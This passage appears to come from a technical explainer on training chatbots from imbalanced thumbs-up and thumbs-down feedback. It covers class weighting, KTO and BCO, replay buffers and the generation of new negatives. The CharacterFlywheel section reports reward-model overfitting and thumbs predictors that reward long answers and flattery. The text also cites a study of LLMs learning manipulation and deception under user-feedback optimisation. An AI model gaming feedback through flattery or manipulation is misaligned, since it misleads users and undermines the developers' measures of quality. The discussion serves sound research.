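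Discarding positives to balance the data loses information. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, 950 positives and 50 negatives are as informative as 95 of each, so cutting the data to 50 of each raises the standard error by 38%. In practice, the loss depends on how few negatives there are. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. With 1 to 10 examples of the rare class, the best probes did better with many common examples than with a balanced set, raising AUC by 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on MASK, an honesty test. With 50 to 150 rare examples, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. The extra common examples also slightly reduced recall on spam text messages, which differed from the training data.

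### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

A predictor trained on balanced data overestimates the probability of a thumbs-down. In an ideal predictor, the base rate *b* of thumbs-up ratings contributes ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)) to the log-odds of a thumbs-up. This term is ln 19, or about 2.94, for the original ratings and zero for balanced ones, so developers add 2.94 to the predicted log-odds to restore realistic probabilities.

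A balanced prediction of 50% then becomes 95%, 20% becomes 83%, and 5% becomes 50%. So a reply is more likely to get a thumbs-down than a thumbs-up only if the balanced predictor gave it less than a 5% chance of approval. If developers balance only partly, say by counting each thumbs-down five times as much as a thumbs-up, the correction is ln 5 (about 1.61).

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it is unnecessary when developers use the predictor only to rank replies. It matters when they use a fixed cut-off or want to forecast the number of complaints. It also has to match the current base rate, so for a chatbot with 80% positive ratings, the constant is ln 4, or about 1.39. Even a corrected probability applies only to replies that users rate, and adding a constant cannot fix a predictor that has memorised its training data.

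### A loss function for single ratings

Developers can also balance ratings when they train the chatbot directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss function for replies labeled positive or negative individually, without a paired reply for comparison. They named it Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used KTO to retrain a model in repeated rounds, each with new thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the latest model's conversations.

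KTO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is usually the version from before this training. For a reply *y* in a conversation *x*, the implied reward is

*r* = ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*))

The reward is positive if training has made the reply more likely. KTO converts it into a value:

*v* = *λ*_D σ(*β*(*r* − *z*₀)) for a liked reply

*v* = *λ*_U σ(*β*(*z*₀ − *r*)) for a disliked reply

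Here σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant *β*, typically 0.1, controls how soon the curve flattens, and *λ*_D and *λ*_U are the class weights for desirable and undesirable replies. The loss is the average of *λ* − *v* over the replies, where *λ* is the weight for each reply's class.

The reference point *z*₀ is the average reward over the replies that the current model would give. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. Sampling enough replies to measure it would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each conversation in a small batch with the reply to a different one, averaging the rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative result with zero. Training treats *z*₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that crudely raising the probability of many replies at once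 also raises *z*₀ and gains nothing, so the model has to learn what makes the liked reply good.

The flat ends of the curve limit the influence of extreme examples. With *z* = *r* − *z*₀, a rating pushes the log-probability of its reply up or down with strength

*λβ* σ(*βz*)(1 − σ(*βz*))

At *β* = 0.1, the product of the two σ terms is 0.25 when *z* is 0, about 0.105 when *z* is ±20, and 0.0066 when *z* is ±50. Once training has lowered a disliked reply's log-probability by 50 relative to the reference point, the rating has about a thirty-eighth of its initial effect. This protects the model from the damage an unlimited penalty can cause. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1.

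KTO also gives little weight to ratings that strongly contradict the model, such as a thumbs-up on a reply that training has made very unlikely. This helps if the rating is a mistake, but if it is a hard and correct example, the model fails to learn from it. The filter has no effect at the start of training from the reference model, because every reward is then zero and every rating gets full weight.

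### Choosing the weight

For *n*_D desirable and *n*_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

1 ≤ *λ*_D *n*_D / (*λ*_U *n*_U) ≤ 1.5

With 950 thumbs-up, 50 thumbs-down and *λ*_D = 1, the weight on a thumbs-down should lie between 12.7 and 19. This rule, which sets the ratio of total thumbs-up weight to total thumbs-down weight, comes from experiments and has exceptions. A ratio below 1 (here, a thumbs-down weight above 19) may work better where avoiding bad replies matters most, as in preventing toxic language. The best ratio also varied with the data. It was 4:3 (a weight of about 14) on a mixture of three datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback, a collection of replies with AI-generated ratings.

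The next table shows how sensitive the results were. The model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on UltraFeedback, with equal numbers of desirable and undesirable replies. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The second column converts each ratio into the weight on a thumbs-down in the example with 950 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down ratings.

| Weighted ratio, desirable to undesirable | Equivalent weight on a thumbs-down | GSM8K | BBH |
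|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 19 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 14.3 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weighting did best on both tests. Doubling the influence of undesirable replies lowered the BBH score by 22 points, so giving them more weight isn't always safer when negative feedback is scarce. A ratio of 1.33, well inside the recommended range, also lowered the BBH score by 7 points, which suggests using the range as a starting point in the search for a good ratio.

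### When the disliked replies are scarce

The main evidence that KTO tolerates imbalance comes from tests with few desirable examples, whereas an improving chatbot runs short of undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B, which left one for every ten undesirable ones. With a weight of 13.33 on the desirable examples, which made the weighted ratio 4:3, the model still outperformed one trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the full set of pairs. They report that this ratio worked best whichever class was in the minority, but their published curve covers only cases where desirable examples were scarce.

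In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which produces text by gradually filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. From about 13,500 labelled training examples, they removed desirable replies in one series of runs and undesirable replies in another, and set the weights so that both classes counted equally. Removing either kind made the model worse, but removing desirable replies did much more harm.

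That result is encouraging for a chatbot whose thumbs-down ratings are running out. However, the test used a fixed dataset and a single round of training, so the model's improvement did not change the number of negative examples.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried KTO with no undesirable examples. The average score over six tests was 31.1 with *β* at 0.1 and 29.6 with *β* at 0.01, compared with 29.7 for ordinary imitation of the same replies. KTO did about as well as imitation, and nothing like the collapse of 2016 occurred.

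Some of KTO's successors choose the reference point differently. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) use a cross-entropy loss to train the implied reward to classify replies as liked or disliked. They prove that this loss is always greater than the DPO loss for the same replies, so reducing it also limits the DPO loss. Their method, BCO, sets the reference point halfway between the average rewards of liked and disliked replies, which tightens this limit.

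Class imbalance can shift this reference point if a program estimates it from a single pooled average. Suppose liked replies have an average reward of 2 and disliked ones −2. The halfway point is 0, but the pooled average of 950 liked and 50 disliked replies is 1.8. A typical liked reply is then only 0.2 above the reference point, while a typical disliked one is 3.8 below it. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prevent this shift by keeping a separate running average for each class and taking the midpoint. Without the separate averages, their results worsened noticeably when the ratio of negatives to positives moved away from 1. But they tried only ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, which are far milder imbalances than the 19 positives per negative in the example above.

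### Fifty complaints are still fifty complaints

Balancing changes the share of negatives but not their number. In the simple model of the two-round cycle, it would prevent a collapse caused by a small share but not one caused by a small count. If only 2 of 1,000 ratings were negative, each would get an inverse-frequency weight of 250, and the predictor would mostly learn the peculiarities of those two conversations. If none were negative, there would be no negatives to weight. The balanced run in 2016 stayed stable, but it also used earlier stories, so its supply of negative replies never ran out.

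Repetition also makes memorisation likely. Three passes over 950 positives with balanced sampling show the model each thumbs-down about 57 times. A large network can learn to recognise those 50 replies individually, by a name or an unusual phrase, without learning why users disliked them. Class weights carry a similar risk, since fitting one heavily weighted example reduces the loss as much as fitting 19 positives. Memorisation shows up as high recall on the thumbs-down in the training data and low recall on held-out ones. Holding out ten thumbs-down for this test leaves only 40 to train on, and recall measured on ten examples is very imprecise.

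### Mistaken clicks count for more

Balancing also magnifies the effect of mistaken thumbs-down ratings. Thumbs-down ratings receive half of the total training weight, so if a share *e* of them are mistakes, those mistakes make up *e*/2 of the total, however few thumbs-down ratings there are. In the running example, a mistaken thumbs-down has 19 times the weight of a mistaken thumbs-up.

The problem gets worse as the chatbot improves. Suppose 1% of people who rate a good reply press thumbs-down by mistake, and everyone who rates a bad reply presses thumbs-down. The table shows the outcome for 10,000 ratings. The last column gives the chance of approval that an ideal predictor, trained on balanced data, would assign to a good reply.

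| Rated replies that are good | Deserved thumbs-down | Mistaken thumbs-down | Mistakes' share of training, unbalanced | Mistakes' share, balanced | Balanced score of a good reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 4.1% | 92% |
| 96% | 400 | 96 | 1.0% | 9.7% | 84% |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 1.0% | 24.9% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100 | 1.0% | 45.5% | 52% |

The second row is close to the example of 950 and 50. The number of mistaken complaints hardly changes from row to row, but the deserved complaints disappear, and balancing shifts their weight to the mistaken ones.

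If the mistakes are random, an ideal predictor still ranks good replies above bad ones, because bad replies get a score of zero in every row. But the gap between them narrows, and a predictor with little data will have trouble detecting it. Systematic mistakes are worse, because if users often press thumbs-down on correct but unwelcome answers, balancing trains the predictor more strongly to rate such answers as bad.

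The personalisation experiments by Ma and colleagues give an idea of the harm. They trained a model to write like one particular person, using that person's texts as positive examples and other people's as negative ones. Many of the "negative" texts shared qualities with the person's own writing, so their labels were partly wrong. On all five writing tasks, texts from KTO and BCO shared fewer single words with the real texts than those from plain imitation did. In review writing, for example, the overlap was 0.298 for KTO, 0.315 for BCO and 0.319 for imitation. Results were less uniform on a second measure, based on the longest sequence of shared words. Both methods beat imitation at writing abstracts, and BCO tied with it on one other task.

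Ma and colleagues corrected the labels statistically. They estimated the overlap, *α*, between the two groups of texts and computed

(average loss on negatives − *α* × average loss on positives if they were labelled negative) / (1 − *α*)

They replaced a negative result with zero, because a flexible model could otherwise use it to overfit. With this correction and the separate running averages, the single-word overlap in review writing rose to 0.353, and the method beat imitation on all five tasks by both measures. Developers could try the same subtraction on thumbs-down ratings, with *α* as the share given to good replies, which they could estimate by having annotators check a sample. This would work best for random mistakes, which fall on typical good replies, but it would not remove complaints about correct refusals, because those refusals differ from the replies that users like.

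Errors in ratings also make progress harder to measure. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators choose the better of two replies and trained reward models on their choices. A model trained on one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair agreed with 70.96% of unanimous verdicts, up from 66.84% before training and about the same as a model trained only on unanimous labels (70.86%). But when tested on single annotators' labels, the first model's accuracy rose only from 59.01% to 60.18%, which hid most of the improvement. Training on noisy labels worked here partly because pairs have no rare class in which errors can concentrate.

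### Why Meta did not optimise directly for thumbs

CharacterFlywheel is Meta's process for improving the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team went through 15 versions, starting from Llama 3.1. The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' comparisons. The team also trained models to predict user reactions, such as giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

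Most of these predictors were trained on replies labeled positive if the reaction occurred and negative otherwise. For a thumbs-up predictor trained this way, a reply with no rating is a negative example, so the training data can be mostly negative, the reverse of the 950 and 50 split.

In a small study, the predictors for thumbs-up and for continued conversation largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model. The team still considered them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could raise its score without giving better replies. Users tended to give a thumbs-up after the final answer but not after a clarifying question, so the predictors scored long answers above questions. Users also often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The predictors also relied too much on the mood of earlier messages, which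 the latest reply could not have affected.

The ratio of positive to negative labels also differed greatly between kinds of use, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could therefore lower its loss by recognising the kind of use, without assessing the reply.

Version 12 showed the danger of relying too heavily on a reward model. On user traffic, the reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was 43.7%. In a week-long trial with real users, engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people used the characters, rose by 0.05%. Engagement depth, the amount of use among those who used them at all, fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

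Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The failure is also one reason they keep predictors of user reactions out of reinforcement learning and use the two best only to help choose replies for the model to imitate. However, they don't show that a thumbs predictor caused the failure, let alone that class imbalance did. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality, since people may spend more time with a chatbot for reasons other than better replies.

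### Balancing within each kind of task

Balancing all the ratings together doesn't remove the task shortcut. Jung and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes well but codes badly, so most thumbs-up come from writing and most thumbs-down from coding. Suppose the 950 and 50 ratings divide as follows.

| Task | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-down after overall balancing (weight 19) | Weight needed to balance the task |
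|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 760 | 10 | 190 | 76 |
| Coding | 190 | 40 | 760 | 4.75 |

After overall balancing, 80% of the weight in writing is positive and 80% of the weight in coding is negative. A predictor that rates all writing positive and all code negative is therefore right on 80% of the weighted data. But it rates good and bad programs the same, so it is no use for improving the chatbot's coding. With a separate weight for each task, positives and negatives count equally in both tasks, and the task alone no longer predicts the rating.

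BCO does this without a list of tasks. A small classifier uses only the user's prompt to estimate how many times as common such prompts are among liked replies as among disliked ones. BCO multiplies the loss on each disliked reply by this ratio. In the example, the ratio is 4 for writing and 0.25 for coding, and multiplying by the overall weight of 19 gives the 76 and 4.75 in the table. Jung and colleagues derive the classifier's formula for equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. With 950 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, the estimates would be 19 times too high unless developers balanced the classifier's training data or divided the estimates by 19.

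Jung and colleagues tested the idea by taking most of the liked replies from one source of prompts and most of the disliked ones from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of reply, KTO and a version of BCO without the matching step made the model worse than it was before training on prompts from the source of the disliked replies, while full BCO still improved it. In a more realistic test, they trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on rated replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its answers won against GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 12.2% of comparisons with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the adjusted reference point, 14.8% with matching and 16.2% with both.

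Separate weights make the shortage of negatives worse in one respect, because they concentrate the negative weight in a few complaints. In the example, ten complaints about writing now carry 80% of it. The 50 complaints are worth only about 15 equally weighted ones by a standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. A single mistaken thumbs-down on a piece of writing counts as much as 76 thumbs-up. Dividing the tasks more finely would leave some with no complaints at all, so developers need to cap the weights or merge small categories.

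Another option is to add each task's log-odds of approval, 4.33 for writing and 1.56 for coding, to a feedback predictor's output during training. Recognising the task then no longer improves the predictor's training loss, and every complaint keeps the same weight. But rare negatives still produce a weak gradient, which is the problem balancing was meant to fix.

Whichever method they use, developers can detect the shortcut by measuring AUC separately for each task. A predictor that uses only the task has an AUC of 0.80 on the example as a whole, but 0.50 within both writing and coding.

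## Replaying old failures

Balancing the ratings cannot help when a round brings no thumbs-down. Developers can save thumbs-down ratings from earlier rounds, when the chatbot was worse and received plenty of them, and mix them into later training. This practice, called replay, makes up for the shortage only if training uses the saved ratings often enough. Old ratings also become less relevant as the chatbot changes, and reusing them can do harm with some training methods.

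### How a replay buffer works

Engineers call the store of old examples a replay buffer. For a chatbot, each retraining round would go as follows:

1. Add the new ratings to the buffer, each with its conversation, its reply, the date and the probability that the deployed model gave to the reply.
2. If the buffer is full, delete some entries, usually the oldest.
3. Fill each training batch by drawing entries at random under some rule, and leave them in the buffer for later batches.
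4. Deploy the newly trained model and collect ratings again.

Suppose each round brings 1,000 ratings. The first round has 500 thumbs-down, and each of the next 99 rounds has 10. After 100 rounds the buffer holds 100,000 ratings, of which 1,490 are negative. That is about 1.5%, only slightly more than the 1% in a single late round, so the number of negatives used in training depends mostly on the rule in step 3.

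| Rule for drawing | Share of draws that are negative | Negatives in a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent-only (last ten rounds) | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| Uniform over the whole buffer | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| Prioritised, *α* = 0.5 | 11% | 3.5 |
| Prioritised, *α* = 1 | 50% | 16 |
| Class-balanced | 50% | 16 |

Under uniform replay, 62% of batches still contain no thumbs-down ratings, compared with 72% under recent-only replay. Class-balanced replay applies balanced sampling to the whole buffer, much as the stable run of 2016 did.

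Prioritised replay draws entry *i* with probability

P(*i*) = *pᵢ*^*α* / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^*α*

where *pᵢ* is the entry's priority and *α* controls how much the priority counts. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) credits the method to Schaul and colleagues, who based the priority on the error in the network's prediction and obtained strong gains on Atari games. The table applies this idea to a feedback predictor that gives every reply the same 98.5% chance of approval. Its error is large on each thumbs-down and small on each thumbs-up, so with *α* = 1 the draw balances itself. But once the predictor has learned the clear cases, its largest errors increasingly fall on ratings that it cannot explain, and mistaken clicks are among them.

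The rule for deleting old entries matters too. A single buffer of 10,000 entries that drops the oldest first would lose all 500 early thumbs-down when round 11 arrived, mostly to make room for more thumbs-up. A separate buffer for 500 negatives would keep some of them until round 50, because only ten new ones arrive per round. *ExpReS-VLA* (2025), a system for adapting robots to new tasks, keeps 50 successes and 50 failures in separate buffers, so its designers can set the ratio of the two in every batch. Each buffer drops its oldest entry when full, and the chance of drawing an entry falls exponentially with its age. In another robot study, *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), successes were scarce instead of failures. The robot succeeded in only 2–5% of early attempts, so the team copied the successes into a second buffer that supplied a fifth of each batch.

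### Agents that forgot their disasters

Game-playing agents can go through a cycle much like the one in the 2016 dialogue experiment. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied deep Q-networks (DQNs) in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016). A DQN estimates the future reward from each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and trains on a replay buffer of its past moves.

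The team designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each move changes it by 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward each turn equals the position, so it is larger higher up the hill, but a player who passes either edge falls off and the game ends. The solution is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. The DQN quickly learned a good strategy, but with more training it collapsed into moving right from every position, and the player fell off the hill.

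Cart-Pole is a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A perfect player never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

Lipton and colleagues attribute the problem to forgetting. A successful agent stops falling, so it stops collecting examples of falls. If it trains on recent experience, the old examples soon leave the buffer. If it samples uniformly from its whole history, they become an ever smaller share of the training data, as the 500 early thumbs-down do in the example above. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because it has no effect once the examples are gone.

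Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability *F* of a disaster within the next few moves. Whenever a disaster happens, the program copies the states just before it into a "danger" buffer and the earlier states of that game into a "safe" one. The fear network trains on equal numbers from each. Because disasters are rare, the program can afford to keep every dangerous state. The DQN then learns from a reduced target:

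target = reward + best estimated future reward − *λF*(next state)

The constant *λ*, the fear factor, rises gradually from zero during training.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The method also did far better than the plain DQN in Cart-Pole, provided it looked far enough ahead. With a horizon of 5 moves, some agents were warned too late to save the pole, so the team used 20. Results were more mixed on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a disaster. The agents with intrinsic fear scored higher in all three games and lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but they lost about as many as the plain DQN in Seaquest. In Freeway, the plain DQN never scored within the time limit, so the improvement there came from faster learning, and we can learn little from it about forgetting.

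The penalty could also make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with a perfect fear network and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most *λε*, where *ε* is how often the best strategy enters a dangerous state. With *λ* = 0.5 and *ε* = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per move.

The team also tried replaying disasters more often when training the DQN itself, without a fear network, but this did no better than the plain DQN. They suspect that the agent needs to learn about the zone before a disaster as well as the disaster. A chatbot may need this less, since a thumbs-down usually refers to the reply just given and not to the end of a long chain of moves. Still, balanced replay worked in one small network and the most similar method failed in another, so its success in 2016 may not carry over to other systems.

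Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, tried a different kind of replay on a simulated car. The car earned 1 point for reaching a target and lost 1 for hitting a wall or another vehicle. It still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, which they also attributed to forgetting. They saved the starting position of each drive that ended badly and sometimes began a new drive from one of those positions. The car then drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not rise, perhaps because it crashed less but also reached fewer targets. Ferguson and Law call their version naive and think a better one might work.

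### Complaints about an older model

An old thumbs-down may concern a mistake that the chatbot no longer makes, whereas falling off the hill is as bad for a new agent as for an old one.

For a feedback predictor, an old rating is still a true record of what a user disliked. But suppose the first chatbot's failures were mostly nonsense, and the current one's are subtle factual errors. In the example of 100 rounds, class-balanced replay would take a third of its negatives from the first round, so the predictor might become good at spotting nonsense and little else. If it caught 95% of 500 old failures but only 40% of 100 recent ones, its overall recall would be 86%. Developers who train on old complaints should therefore test on recent ones.

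Training the chatbot directly on old complaints is riskier. In *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that repeatedly penalising the same stored reply shrinks its probability exponentially if the penalty has no limit. The effect on other replies depends on *ρ*, the total weight of the negatives divided by that of the positives.

Take a question with two possible replies, A and B. Suppose that A received 70% of the stored thumbs-up and half of the stored thumbs-down, and B received the rest. If *ρ* is below 1 and the result lies between 0 and 1, the model settles at giving A with probability

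(0.7 − 0.5*ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

Without negatives, the model settles at giving A 70% of the time. This share rises to 75% at *ρ* = 0.2 and 90% at *ρ* = 0.5. From *ρ* = 0.6 upwards, the model no longer settles at a mix of replies and moves towards giving A every time. So moderate use of old negatives favours the better reply, but heavy use eliminates an acceptable one.

Class-balanced replay with rewards of +1 and −1 sets *ρ* to 1. In Huo and colleagues' theory, training at that ratio has no stable result unless the liked and disliked replies have the same average. The theory assumes that training reuses a fixed store without limit. A penalty for moving away from a reference model restores a stable point, and KTO's flattened curve also weakens repeated penalties. A feedback predictor avoids the problem because cross-entropy pulls its predictions towards the observed ratings. Balanced replay is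 therefore safer for training a predictor than for penalising replies directly.

### Correcting for age

The classical correction is to multiply each old rating by an importance weight, the ratio of the reply's current probability to its original one. Suhr and Artzi capped this weight at 1. But exact weights would largely undo the benefit of replay. For example, 500 old thumbs-down ratings on replies that are now 50 times less likely would count only as much as 10 new ones.

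The weights are also unstable for long replies, because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If each of 200 tokens has become 2% more likely, the reply's weight is about 52. If each has become 2% less likely, it is about 0.018. Programs usually cap the weights or apply them token by token.

Developers can instead let old entries expire. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) deleted stored answers to mathematics problems after a fixed number of training steps. Without replay, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 15.75% on five tests and solved 27.6% of problems in at least one of several attempts. These figures rose to 16.58% and 32.4% with a limit of 10 steps, but were 15.28% and 26.7% with a limit of 60. Each setting had only one training run, but the results suggest that replay can become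 harmful rather quickly.

An age limit of 10 steps is poorly suited to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A single pass over 10,000 ratings in batches of 32 takes more than 300 steps, so even the newest ratings would expire early in the round. Step sizes differ between systems, so the 10-step figure doesn't transfer directly. A strict limit also deletes the old failures that the buffer was meant to preserve. *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) combines an age limit with sampling balanced across questions. The balanced sampling stops a few questions from dominating but does not bring back expired failures.

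Re-scoring judges an old reply by its probability under the current model and ignores its age. Huo and colleagues compute *D* = −ln π, where π is that probability. A negative keeps its full weight while *D* is below a threshold *τ*. Beyond the threshold, the weight is

exp(−*λ*(*D* − *τ*)/*c*)

where *λ*/*c* sets how fast the weight falls. If the threshold corresponds to a probability of 10% and *λ*/*c* is 1, a reply that now has a probability of 1% gets a tenth of its original weight. A mistake that the model is still likely to make counts in full, however old the complaint.

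In a simulated task, removing the least probable negatives stopped performance from collapsing, while removing the others made little difference. Huo and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a fixed store of right and wrong solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The model solved 15.7% of new puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 14.0% after training on right solutions alone. The gain is small and comes from the best settings over two runs, but training without any fresh examples was a severe test.

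For V3.2, DeepSeek's engineers used a simpler filter that left out negative answers when the current model's probabilities had moved too far from the original ones (*Read on DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). Stale positive answers can also do harm. In *CARM* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored 75.6% on three years of AIME problems when stale answers of both kinds were filtered, compared with 60.3% when only negative ones were. On a programming test, the scores were 50.6% and 42.2%.

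A buffer can also store the prompt without the reply, as Ferguson and Law did with starting positions. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), a method that improves a model's written instructions, fills a fixed share of each batch with tasks that the model failed earlier and has it retry them. The new attempts always come from the current model, but a chatbot's developers would need someone to rate them.

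### Replay for language models

Most recent work on replay for language models focuses on reducing computation. Reinforcement learning usually discards an answer after one update, although generating answers takes most of the computation. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* reports that reusing answers greatly reduces computation without lowering final accuracy. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a summary of that work, reports a reduction of up to 40% and says that older answers helped preserve variety and delayed or prevented the collapse that can follow a peak in accuracy.

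The theory behind the work gives the best number of training examples per new one as

√(*μ* / (*r* + 1/*x*))

Here *μ* is the ratio of the resources needed to get a new example to those needed to train on one, *r* measures how correlated the stored examples are, and *x* is the buffer's size divided by the number of new examples per step. For a given buffer, quadrupling *μ* doubles the best amount of reuse. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that language models can produce fresh answers relatively easily. That weakens the case for replay in mathematics, where a program marks the answers, but complaints from real users are much harder to get.

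Many designs nevertheless favour old successes. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) found that training on another model's answers works better with more emphasis on positive rewards than on negative ones. For a similar reason, the 2026 replay work reserves part of its buffer for correct answers. *RLEP* (2025) collects answers from a fully trained model and mixes them into a second training run. According to the survey, it keeps only verified successes. *ExGRPO* ranks stored answers by how often the model solved the question and by the model's uncertainty. On average, it scored 3.5 points higher than training without replay on mathematics tests and 7.6 points higher on general ones.

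Yoo and colleagues' method looks better suited to rare failures. It replays answers more often if they have a large GRPO advantage, positive or negative. If seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65 and each right one 0.38, so with *α* = 0.5 the program draws the wrong answer 2.6 times as often as any given right one. Every batch keeps all its new answers and adds half as many old ones. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests over three training runs.

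| Training | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 11.18% | 15.86% | 27.77% |
| Uniform replay, old and new answers pooled | 11.30% | 15.77% | 26.94% |
| Prioritised replay added to new answers | 11.79% | 16.46% | 29.43% |

Prioritised replay came first at every size, but the 4B model's gain of 1.66 points was smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit may also have come mainly from rare successes, since correct answers were in the minority in 99% of the 4B model's highest-priority groups before training. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

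*R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replaying failures for a model that has stopped making them. It stores every answer in a buffer, grouped by question. When the new answers to a question are all correct or all incorrect, it retrieves old answers of the opposite kind, so that the group contains both and GRPO can compute an update.

The old failure then has a strong influence. With rewards of 1 and 0, adding one old wrong answer to eight right ones gives it an advantage of −2.83, compared with 0.35 for each right answer. The old answer therefore accounts for half of the group's total advantage in absolute value. Jiang and colleagues scale down the advantages in mixed groups to limit this kind of effect.

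They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Without replay, its score fell from 47.5% to 35.6% on AIME 2024 and from 54.6% to 45.7% on a set of Olympiad problems. But the comparison removed old successes and old failures together, so it doesn't show how much the failures contributed. The successes may have mattered more on hard problems. The method also needs an earlier failure on exactly the same question, which is available in mathematics training because the problems are repeated. Users of a live chatbot seldom send the same conversation twice, so developers would have to match each prompt with similar ones. A reply that was wrong for one user may then be right for another.

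## Finding or producing new negative examples

Stored complaints become less relevant with each version of a chatbot, so developers eventually need new negative examples. They can have the chatbot give replies other than its top-ranked one, infer ratings for replies that users didn't rate, or produce bad replies artificially.

### Random replies

The simplest form of exploration is the epsilon-greedy rule. The chatbot picks a reply at random with probability *ε* and otherwise gives the reply it rates best.

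In the 2016 experiment, forward prediction stayed accurate on both tasks when *ε* was 0.5, but not when it was 0.25. In a product that sends a million replies a day, an *ε* of 0.5 would make 500,000 of them random, and many users would leave.

Even a much smaller *ε* adds many bad replies. If users press thumbs-down on about 5.8% of bad replies, as the BlenderBot 3 estimates suggest, collecting 1,000 such ratings takes about 17,200 random replies. A chatbot that sends a million replies a day would produce that many in one day with *ε* at 1.7%. If it is otherwise right 99% of the time, its bad replies that day would rise from 10,000 to about 27,000.

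These ratings would also be nearly useless, because developers can label a plainly wrong reply, such as a pancake recipe in response to a tax question, themselves without showing it to anyone. Random answers were more useful in 2016 because even the wrong ones were the right kind of answer, and the teacher corrected them.

### Plausible alternatives

A more informative choice is a reply that is likely under the model but not its top choice. Chatbots that sample their replies already explore a little in this way, and *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that simple forms of online training rely on this randomness alone. But *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that after a few unfavourable judgements, a model may stop giving a kind of reply before it has been properly tested.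 The paper proposes a bonus for kinds of replies that past comparisons have covered poorly.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses which replies to get feedback on. It draws 16 replies to each prompt from a model with 9 billion parameters. Its reward model includes 100 small networks that each estimate which of two replies a person would prefer, and the system requests feedback on the pair for which their estimates vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

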